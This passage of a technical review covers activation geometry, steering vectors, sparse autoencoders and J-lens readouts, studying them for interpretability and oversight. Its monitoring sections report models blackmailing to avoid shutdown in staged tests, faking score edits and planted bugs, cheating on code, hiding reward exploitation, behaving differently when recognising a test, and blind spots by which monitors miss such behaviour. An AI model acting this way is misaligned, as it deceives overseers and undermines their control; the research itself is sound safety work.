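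They also tested whether steering along low-variance axes harms ordinary text prediction less. They split each concept direction and added only the part along either the top 10% or the bottom 10% of axes by variance. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same difference at some strengths, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. At a higher strength in Qwen, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 82% and the low-variance part by 197,000%.

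Acharya and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that models store concepts on low-variance axes because changing concepts there disrupts grammar less. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering along those axes did less damage, but concept directions were no more concentrated on them than random directions were. In Qwen2.5-3B, concept directions were strongly concentrated on them, but steering along them did no less damage.

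### Regions with their own main directions

PCA describes all activations with one set of axes, but activations from different kinds of text may vary along different directions. Suppose half of all activations lie near one point and half near another, 20 units apart. The first group varies only from left to right and the second only up and down, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the line between the two points is perpendicular to both of these directions, variation along that line accounts for 99% of the total variance, and the other two directions account for about 0.5% each. Keeping only the first principal component would preserve which group an activation belongs to but lose how it varies within that group.

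Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a model of this kind to 100 million activations each from several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It divides activation space into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region k has a center μ_k and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W_k:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here x is the activation and z is a list of ten coordinates within the region. Some regions covered a broad theme such as film genres, and others covered one word in different contexts. In a region for the word "National", one local direction was associated with sports leagues and another with committees and congresses.

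Shafran and colleagues tested whether these regions and directions help locate information that the model uses. For each method, they learned which components to change to alter a single fact, such as a city's continent, without altering others. On Gemma, regions and local directions scored 85.7% for continents, 64.0% for languages and 60.0% for countries, compared with 70.0%, 56.0% and 53.0% for PCA. They also beat PCA on all three on Llama. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, regions and local directions scored slightly higher than PCA on Gemma but lower on Llama (70.5% compared with 74.3%).

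In Gemma, using only the region centers was enough for continents, languages and countries, but it cut the score for the position of the correct answer from 80% to 39%. Much of the information about position therefore lay in the variation within regions, which can be a small part of the total variance and still determine which answer the model gives.

With ten directions per region, a model with 8,000 regions has 80,000 local directions, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations. As with the J-space, each activation can have a short description even if activations across all texts use every dimension. Shafran and colleagues chose ten directions partly to keep training practical, so their results don't establish how many a region needs.

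## Consequences for steering

Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector v is often a contrastive direction, the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a trait, and researchers add a multiple of it at one layer:

h → h + cv

The vector v is the same for every input, and only its strength c is adjustable. The two sets of texts rarely differ in only one trait. Polite messages may also be longer and more formal, in which case v contains some of those differences too. If one of them lies along a stiff direction, even a small amount changes the output a lot, and raising c until the intended trait appears also amplifies the unwanted difference.

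### Side effects of fixed vectors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this spillover for 67 behaviors, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered about 50 of the behaviors one at a time, at strengths that kept the text fluent, and had another model score every answer for all 67 on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so pushing in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause such effects.

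The side effects also resembled one another. A single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser, accounted for about 64% of their variance. Ong and colleagues estimated that the side effects had about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled data. We would expect this if the later layers amplify a few directions that many steering vectors partly share. But the vectors may simply have a large component in common, and we can't tell the two explanations apart without the pullback Fisher matrix G.

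*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Stronger steering generally caused a larger average decline across 11 measures of fluency, ability and safety. No method that alters activations produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more decline. Weak steering sometimes improved other scores, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. Side effects therefore depend on the direction of steering as well as its strength.

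### The least-disturbing step

Suppose we have a score for the concept we want to change, such as the log-odds of one answer over another, and q is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. A small step δ changes the score by q·δ and the output by ½δᵀGδ nats. To change the score by ρ with as little change in output as possible, we solve

minimize ½δᵀGδ, subject to q·δ = ρ

At the minimum, no small change to δ that preserves the score can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, Gδ, must therefore be a multiple of q, which makes δ proportional to G⁻¹q. Some eigenvalues of G are close to zero, and dividing by them would give enormous steps that the quadratic formula doesn't cover. Adding a constant α to every eigenvalue prevents this:

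δ = ρ(G + αI)⁻¹q / (qᵀ(G + αI)⁻¹q)

The step along each eigenvector is proportional to the gradient's component divided by λ + α, so it is short where the output is sensitive. If α is much larger than all the eigenvalues, the step follows q, as if the output were equally sensitive in every direction.

Take two directions with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and a score that rises equally fast along both, so q = (1, 1). With α = 0, each of these steps raises the score by 0.2:

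| Step | Stiff part | Sloppy part | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.505 nats |
| Least-disturbing | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.020 nats |
| Stiff direction only | 0.200 | 0 | 2.000 nats |

The least-disturbing step gets almost all of its effect from the sloppy direction. It is 40% longer than the gradient step but changes the output only 1/25 as much. Setting α to 1 gives nearly the same result, but setting it to 100 raises the change in output to 0.23 nats.

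How much G reduces the change in output depends on the concept. If the score rose only along the stiff direction, any step that raised it would have to use that direction, and G wouldn't help. If the score rose only along the sloppy direction, the gradient step would already be the best one, but a vector made from averages could still do badly. With equal parts along both directions, that vector would change the output by 2.02 nats to raise the score by 0.2, when a change of 0.02 nats would be enough.

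Wang and colleagues show that any other step with the same effect on the score disturbs the model's output by ½eᵀGe more than the least-disturbing step does, where e is the difference between the two steps. Differences along sloppy directions add almost nothing to this amount, so a fixed vector can point far from the least-disturbing step and still work nearly as well.

### A test on verb forms

Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on three changes to English verbs: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They measured the new form's share of the total probability on a list of verb forms. With each method, they steered until this share reached 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, so that methods could be compared at the same effect on the verb. To measure the off-target change, they removed all the listed verb forms, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and computed the KL divergence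 from the original distribution.

The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target divergence to FishBack's. The figures in brackets are the share of cases in which FishBack's divergence was lower. The table covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers tested in the larger models.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (CAA) | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
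| Difference of two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| Classifier direction (ITI) | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| Trained direction (ReFT) | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Fitted transformation (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |
| Gradient step without G | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

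FishBack usually beat even the best of the five alternatives for each case, but it lost about a third of the time. Nobody could pick that best alternative in practice, because doing so requires knowing the results in advance.

The last row isolates the contribution of G, because both methods use the same gradient and the same procedure. The gain is modest in GPT-2 Small. G's eigenvalues there are so uneven that the formula would allow a gain of more than a factor of ten million if a gradient were split in the worst possible way between the stiffest and sloppiest directions. The gradients for verb forms are evidently far from that case.

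Wang and colleagues also modified the step, because the formula's direction can align so weakly with the gradient that reaching the target would take impractically long steps. They fixed the cosine similarity between the step and the gradient at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. The formula's own direction typically had a similarity of 0.13 to 0.45 in GPT-2 Small and 0.68 to 0.87 in the larger models. Because of this change, the experiment tests the optimum less exactly, though it is still a good test of whether G helps.

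The comparison is harder to interpret because it includes only cases where both methods reached the target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached 13% of its targets, so its ratio there describes only the few cases where it worked. In Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached only 68% to 75% of its targets, and the gradient step without G reached 23% to 36%.

The advantage mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the two larger models, where only 3 of 36 comparisons remained statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalues being less uneven there than at the early layers. In GPT-2 Small, where the unevenness hardly changes with depth, all 18 comparisons at the last layer tested were significant.

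### Predicting the saving

If G is the right guide to side effects, it should also predict how large the saving will be. For any direction u, the output change per squared unit of concept change is proportional to

uᵀGu / (q·u)²

The expected saving is this quantity for the gradient divided by its value for the least-disturbing direction, with nothing fitted to the results. In the two-direction example, the ratio is 25.5.

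Picozzi compared this prediction with 3,515 measurements from 11 models in six families, at three depths and for three steering objectives. The median ratio of measured to predicted saving was 0.967. On logarithmic scales, the measured saving rose almost one for one with the prediction, so G also predicted which cases would have large savings.

The prediction was less accurate for larger steps. With each model weighted equally, the measured saving averaged 92% of the prediction at the smallest of three step sizes, 86% at the middle one and 76% at the largest. The saving was also smaller at layers closer to the output.

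For larger changes, one can recompute the direction after every small step. Picozzi did this for both kinds of step and found that steps chosen with G accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the other kind. These reductions are much larger than those for verb forms, partly because Picozzi's changes were smaller. The largest was 0.4 in log-odds, which moves an even choice between two answers to about 60–40, while moving it to 90–10 takes 2.2. Picozzi also added up the divergence along the path, whereas Wang and colleagues measured it at the end and excluded the verb forms.

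Recomputing the step for every prompt loses the main convenience of a fixed vector. Picozzi therefore computed a single update from four prompts and applied it unchanged to eight others, using G averaged over a separate set of protected texts, on which the model's outputs should change little. The tests covered four models and two aims: making the model prefer true statements, and making it agree less readily with the user. The average change went in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength, and outputs on the protected texts changed several times less than under the equivalent gradient update.

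### Cost and blind spots

Adding a fixed vector takes almost no computation. For one prompt in an 8-billion-parameter model, FishBack needs the equivalent of about 280 forward passes through the later layers to approximate G, and about two more for each of its 30 steps. Picozzi's full calculations fitted in GPU memory only for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A reusable update spreads the computation over many prompts. The largest models in these steering tests are far smaller than the leading models.

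The concepts are also narrow. Gradients are easy to compute for verb endings and true or false capital cities because these have lists of right and wrong tokens, but there is no such list for honesty over a long conversation. A trained classifier's output could be used as the score, but the step would then be only as good as the classifier.

Steering can also have an important side effect even when the KL divergence is low. Suppose it raises the probability that a model starts to comply with a dangerous request from 0.1% to 1%. The divergence is about 0.007 nats, roughly the same as shifting the choice between two synonyms from 50–50 to 56–44. Including dangerous requests among the protected texts would help, but the divergence still wouldn't give this change any extra weight.

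None of the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues tested uses G, so we don't yet know whether using G saves enough for steering to beat a good prompt.

### Downstream connections

Both q and G depend on what the later layers do with a direction. Knowing what those layers do can also help researchers choose among directions that look alike.

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), working at Anthropic, asked a model for the color of grass and found two learned features that were active on the word "green". The two features had similar example texts and promoted similar words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The ineffective feature fed into later features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colors in software. When they asked for the hex value of green,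 suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the right feature scored 0.457 when Claude saw only example texts, so this standard way of describing features was barely better than guessing. Adding each feature's strongest downstream connections improved the score modestly, to 0.381, and adding the words it promotes as well improved it to 0.355. The sample is small, and they present the results as preliminary.

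In a fictional test, Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, but it normally recognizes the test and refuses. Several features seemed to concern desperation, and the method picked out the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Among the candidates, only strengthening that feature led to blackmail.

Ong and colleagues used a related idea to forecast side effects. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how behaviors affected each other, partly because steering toward one behavior can affect a second differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity measure gives the same value whichever vector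 comes first, even when weighted by G, so it can't predict both effects.

Instead, they used ordinary text to learn a linear map from the steered layer to one a few layers later. They passed each steering vector through this map and applied a linear classifier for each behavior to the result. For the strongest tenth of predicted side effects, this method predicted the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was much worse at ranking side effects by size and sign, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39.

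For the total change in output, G is far more accurate. Picozzi deleted individual sparse-autoencoder features from activations in Pythia-410M 303 times. Ranking the deletions by the change in output predicted from G gave almost the same order as ranking them by measured KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.997. Ranking them by how strongly each feature was active gave a correlation of 0.896.

### Single directions for broad traits

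Fixed vectors can control character traits as well as verb endings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes persona vectors, contrastive directions derived by an automated procedure from a written description of a trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting the vector suppresses it, which could help correct personality changes during fine-tuning.

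In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls whether a model behaves like its usual assistant character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the normal assistant. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen often invented a human life with a birthplace and years of work experience, while strong pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose. Pushing toward the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask the model to play a malicious character, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

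To limit side effects, Lu and colleagues also tried a conditional version. If v is the axis, with length 1, and τ is a threshold, the activation becomes

h → h + v · max(τ − h·v, 0)

The method moves an activation toward the assistant end only if it falls short of a threshold, and then only as far as the threshold. Applying this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used the same kinds of test to choose the layers and the threshold, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

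Adjusting a single number can thus control a broad trait in large models, but this doesn't mean the axis is unusually stiff. The axis is close to the direction in which the roles differ most, so its influence may come from how far activations naturally move along it. To find out, one would have to compare the effects of equally long steps along this axis and other directions, or compute G.

### Sufficient, but not unique

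Even for the assistant character, more than one direction works for steering. Lu and colleagues compared their axis with the first principal component of the role activations and found that the two worked about equally well, although they can be up to about 45° apart at the middle layer.

This should be common because changing a concept by a set amount imposes only one equation on the step δ, the constraint q·δ = ρ used to find the least-disturbing step. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the steps that satisfy it fill 4,095 dimensions. In the two-direction example, steps of 0.2 along the stiff and sloppy directions are perpendicular and raise the score equally, so a test that measures only the score can't distinguish them. But the stiff step changes the output 100 times as much as the sloppy one.

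If a direction has no effect on the output, we can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the result, so we can't tell the new vector from the original even from the full output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this within the linear approximation. In real models, most sloppy directions have a small effect rather than none, so the equivalence is approximate and should fail for large additions.

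Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is weak evidence if the steering vector is much longer than 1. They then compared vectors from two extraction methods, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, and the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This result is also ambiguous, because two vectors will produce similar scores if neither has much effect. The pair with a similarity of −0.54 makes this plausible, since reversing a vector should reverse its effect for small steps.

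Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction. The unsteered model may still produce the behavior through another mechanism, and removing the direction may leave the behavior intact. To test for other mechanisms, researchers have to block one and check which effects remain. For example, Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space coordinates fixed and found that the rest of a concept's vector lost most of its effect.

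## Consequences for monitoring

Most tools for overseeing a language model use only part of each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps a few dozen learned directions, a linear classifier keeps one, and the J-lens gives a short list of words. Developers often judge such tools by how closely they reconstruct the activation. But if the output depends mostly on a few directions, a tool can capture nearly all of the activation's variance and still miss those directions.

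### What a missed direction costs

Suppose a tool replaces each activation with an approximation, and let e be the difference between the two. If the later layers received the approximation, the next-token prediction would change by about ½eᵀGe nats. This equals ½ tr(Geeᵀ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If G is the same for all inputs, averaging over them gives

expected KL ≈ ½ tr(GΣ), where Σ is the average of eeᵀ

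Σ is the second-moment matrix of the missed part. Unlike a covariance matrix, it includes any error that is the same on every input. In G's eigenbasis, the formula multiplies each direction's sensitivity by the mean squared error along it, sums the products and halves the total.

Take two directions, A and B, along which activations vary around zero:

| Missed direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Share of variance lost | Expected output change |
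|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.05 nats |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.5 nats |

A tool that kept only A would capture 99% of the variance, but its approximation would change the output ten times as much as keeping only B would.

Sensitivity alone is also a poor way to choose which directions to keep, because omitting a very stiff direction causes little error if activations hardly vary along it. If G and the covariance matrix C have the same eigenvectors, the best directions to keep are those with the largest eigenvalues of CG, the measure from the theory section that combines variance and sensitivity.

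In real models G differs between inputs, so one has to compute ½eᵀGe for each input and then average the results. Using an averaged G can badly underestimate the effect on the output if the tool makes its largest errors where the output is most sensitive. Suppose the sensitivity along a direction and the tool's squared error along it are both 1 on the same 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each averages 0.1, so using the averages gives ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 nats, but the true average is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 nats.

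### Reconstruction errors in sparse autoencoders

Standard SAE training minimizes the squared length of e while limiting the number of active features. It therefore weights errors in all directions equally, as if G were the identity matrix.

Lee and Heimersheim followed up a puzzling result that Wes Gurnee had published earlier in 2024. Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original, and he called these reconstruction errors pathological.

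Uneven sensitivity could produce this result. In 768 dimensions, a random error of squared length 1 has an average squared length of 1/768 along each direction. If ten directions have a sensitivity of 1 and the others have a sensitivity of 0, the random error changes the output by 0.0065 nats. An error with 5% of its squared length in those ten directions changes it by 0.025 nats, almost four times as much. Even a slight tendency toward stiff directions would therefore make SAE errors change the output much more than random errors of the same size.

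As in the plateau experiments, random changes with the covariance of real activations are a fairer baseline. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled such changes to the length of the SAE errors, they affected the output about as much as the errors did. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs with different numbers of active features, but the match varied considerably between layers.

The better baseline makes an SAE's errors less surprising, but they still change the model's predictions just as much. If the errors do as much damage as covariance-matched noise of the same length, training hasn't shifted them toward sloppy directions. For oversight, the size of the change in predictions matters more than how it compares with the effect of noise. One can measure it easily, without G, by running the later layers on the reconstruction and computing the KL divergence from the original prediction.

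Some SAEs are trained to minimize this divergence directly. Lee and Heimersheim found that these "end-to-end" SAEs typically make larger errors in activation space but change the output less, as the formula predicts. When they extended the errors further in the same directions, the output changed little at first and then sharply from a length of about 50 units, so these directions are sloppy only up to about that length. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are on average 82 units apart. Pushing along the features of end-to-end SAEs also had no more effect on the output than pushing along those of ordinary SAEs, possibly because the end-to-end features are spread more evenly over the space.

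Later work has made it harder to treat SAE errors as harmless noise. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. A monitoring team therefore can't expect the errors to average out over many texts, or assume that a bigger SAE will fix them.

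Reconstruction error also doesn't determine which information survives. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features, while each preserves some readouts better than the other. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction halves only the first activation, and another halves only the second. Both have a total squared error of 0.25, but a monitor that reads the first coordinate gets correct values only from the second reconstruction.

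Even a perfect reconstruction can leave the features undetermined. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along a single direction, infinitely many SAEs reconstruct them exactly, some with features almost perpendicular to that direction. These SAEs use a pair of features tilted to opposite sides of the true direction, so that their sideways parts cancel. If each is tilted by 80°, each must be 2.9 times as long as the activation. Deleting both leaves an error as long as the activation, but deleting only one leaves an error 2.9 times as long. The effect of deleting a feature here depends mostly on how the SAE happened to split the activation.

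Real SAEs can also learn different directions in different training runs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction error can appear to settle while the directions from different runs are still barely more similar than random ones. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own variables.

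### Which features to inspect first

An SAE can have thousands of features, and people reviewing a model can examine only some of them. Ranking features by G may be a better way to choose where to start than the obvious method, ranking them by activation strength. In the 303 feature deletions described in the section on steering, Picozzi found that G ranked the effects more accurately than activation strength did (0.997 compared with 0.896). The deletions covered 57 features of one SAE, on texts he hadn't used to select the features.

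Activation strength did well because deleting a strongly active feature moves the activation further, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the output is to that feature's direction. A reviewer who relies on activation strength will usually be right about which features matter most, but may overlook a weakly active feature in a stiff direction.

KL divergence doesn't show whether a feature affects the behavior under review, so Picozzi also divided each feature's squared effect on a chosen score by its overall effect on the output, as estimated by G. This ratio had a correlation of 0.935 with the share of the total probability change that fell on the relevant tokens. Attribution patching, a common method that multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the score, had a correlation of 0.506. Attribution patching correlated better with the raw size of the effect on the score, at 0.987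 compared with 0.525 for the ratio. The ratio is therefore better for finding features that affect one behavior and little else, and attribution patching is better for finding features with the largest effect on that behavior.

These results come from one SAE in a small model and cover only information that the SAE captured. Picozzi suggests weighting SAE training by output sensitivity so that the features describe what matters to the model's behavior. This would lower ½ tr(GΣ) but would also discard whatever has little effect on the outputs used to compute G.

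### J-space readouts in safety audits

The J-space holds at most about a tenth of the variance, so it is a good test of how much a small part of the activation can reveal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to several of Anthropic's safety tests.

In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. Early in the prompt it also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognized the situation as staged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that earlier Claude models sometimes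 threatened blackmail in this scenario but Sonnet 4.5 never does.

The researchers checked whether this recognition affected the model's behavior by removing the directions for 28 tokens related to testing and fiction, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Its good behavior therefore depended partly on recognizing the test, and that recognition depended on a small set of directions.

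Other examples came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file that contained the score. The readout included "realistic" while the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. In another session, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed plans, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word connected with deception.

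In these cases, the researchers already knew what the model had done when they interpreted the words. Tests on models deliberately trained to have flaws are more systematic. One such model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its answers begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the ten highest-ranked in the readout. They found many in the cheating model and essentially none in a normal one.

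The words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet through the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and later safety training made them less common. The researchers found no sign of them in any version on requests that didn't involve code.

Another model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its 25 highest-ranked words even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without this goal. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier layers. Correcting for what the later layers do to an activation can therefore reveal a hidden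 goal that the logit lens misses.

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the J-lens readout into a score for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They compared the score with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that writes a text description of an activation. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This makes it useful for choosing transcripts to review, but flagged positions are so rare that false alarms would be a problem. If the score raised an alarm at 10% of the unflagged positions, it would produce about 9,400 false alarms and at most 198 alarms that matched the autoencoder's flags.

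### Gaps in the readouts

An automated investigator used the J-lens to check 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts. In four transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator using the natural-language autoencoder. In a fifth, where the model answered an English message in Russian, one claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before reading "vodka", the first Russian cue. The J-lens showed no Russian-related words that early, and the investigator rejected the claim. Human analysts had used the autoencoder to help establish the correct answers, which gave that tool an advantage.

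A concept that needs several tokens, such as "prompt injection", appears in the readout as separate words, and more abstract concepts may not appear at all. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Leverage" and "threatening" could describe the model's own plan or its assessment of someone else's. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of some readouts, and they can't tell whether the nearly empty readouts in the first third of the layers reflect the model or a failure of the method.

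A model can have and use information even when the matching word is missing from the J-space readout. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text in the past tense, a linear measure of tense with the J-space part removed rose by six standard deviations, and the model continued in the correct tense, but "past" stayed far down the readout. The word appeared in the readout when they asked the model about the tense directly. They warn that a harmful behavior could likewise become so well practiced that it bypasses the J-space, and they don't consider J-space monitoring sufficient by itself.

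### Sloppy directions can still matter

The missed-information formula assigns almost no penalty to missing a direction that barely affects the measured output. As with the biological models, that penalty depends on which outputs one measures, and next-token predictions on ordinary text cover only a small part of what a model can do.

A direction may affect the output only later. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have put a thought into its activations and asked it to identify the thought. While the model read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning". The model didn't start its answer with the word, but in most trials it gave the right word when it came to name the thought.

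They then switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most selectively carry J-space content from one position to another. On ordinary text, this changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But the model reported the added thought in 9% of trials, down from 54%. A tool designed to preserve next-token predictions could discard much of what these heads carry. Summing sensitivity over later tokens, as G_seq does, helps only if the sampled continuations include a question that makes the model use the information.

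A direction may also matter only on rare inputs, and averaging over ordinary text hides its effect. Monitoring teams often care most about such inputs, such as requests for help with an attack, so they should measure output sensitivity on them separately.

Further training can make a sloppy direction important without changing the activation itself. If a later layer computes a score from two coordinates with weights of 1 and 0, the second coordinate has no effect. If fine-tuning changes its weight to 0.5, the output becomes a quarter as sensitive to it as to the first coordinate. A tool built from a sensitivity matrix computed before the fine-tuning would ignore a direction that now matters.

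Gurnee and colleagues observed a related change when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and, without interrupting to ask for reflection, requested a progress report. Training lowered the reports' dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. These directions therefore affected this behavior only after training. This doesn't prove that the later layers had become more sensitive to them, because training also made these words more prominent in the activations, so there was more to remove.

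### Information that the output doesn't use

Activations often contain information that a classifier can read but later layers don't use. A classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information, which is a familiar problem in explaining model behavior. Unused information can still be valuable for oversight. If a model represents a statement as false but repeats it anyway, an overseer would want to read the direction that separates true from false, even though that direction may have no effect on the answer.

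In a milder example, Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer with the option it had previously rejected, for instance in a choice between animal welfare and cheaper food. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, but the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases and never switched to arguing for the one it had preferred. A monitor that read only the text would have missed this conflict.

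How much of an activation a tool must capture therefore depends on the tool's purpose. A tool that monitors what a model is doing now must capture the information that affects the model's current outputs, and ½ tr(GΣ) is a reasonable test of this if G covers later tokens and the inputs that matter. A small part of the activation may be enough for a given input, but that part can change from one input to the next.

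Detecting latent knowledge or dispositions is harder because the relevant outputs may not have occurred yet, so a low expected output change is no reason to discard a direction. Researchers need classifiers trained to detect what the model knows, whether or not it uses that knowledge, and prompts that could bring out the disposition. For example, a search limited to ordinary conversation would have found nothing in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

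Keeping some complete activations also helps, since nobody knows in advance which directions will matter. At two bytes per number, a 4,096-dimensional activation takes about 8 kilobytes, so one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation take about 8 megabytes. Storing 32 SAE features per token instead takes about 0.2 megabytes, but anyone who later learns of a new risk can't search the directions the SAE left out.
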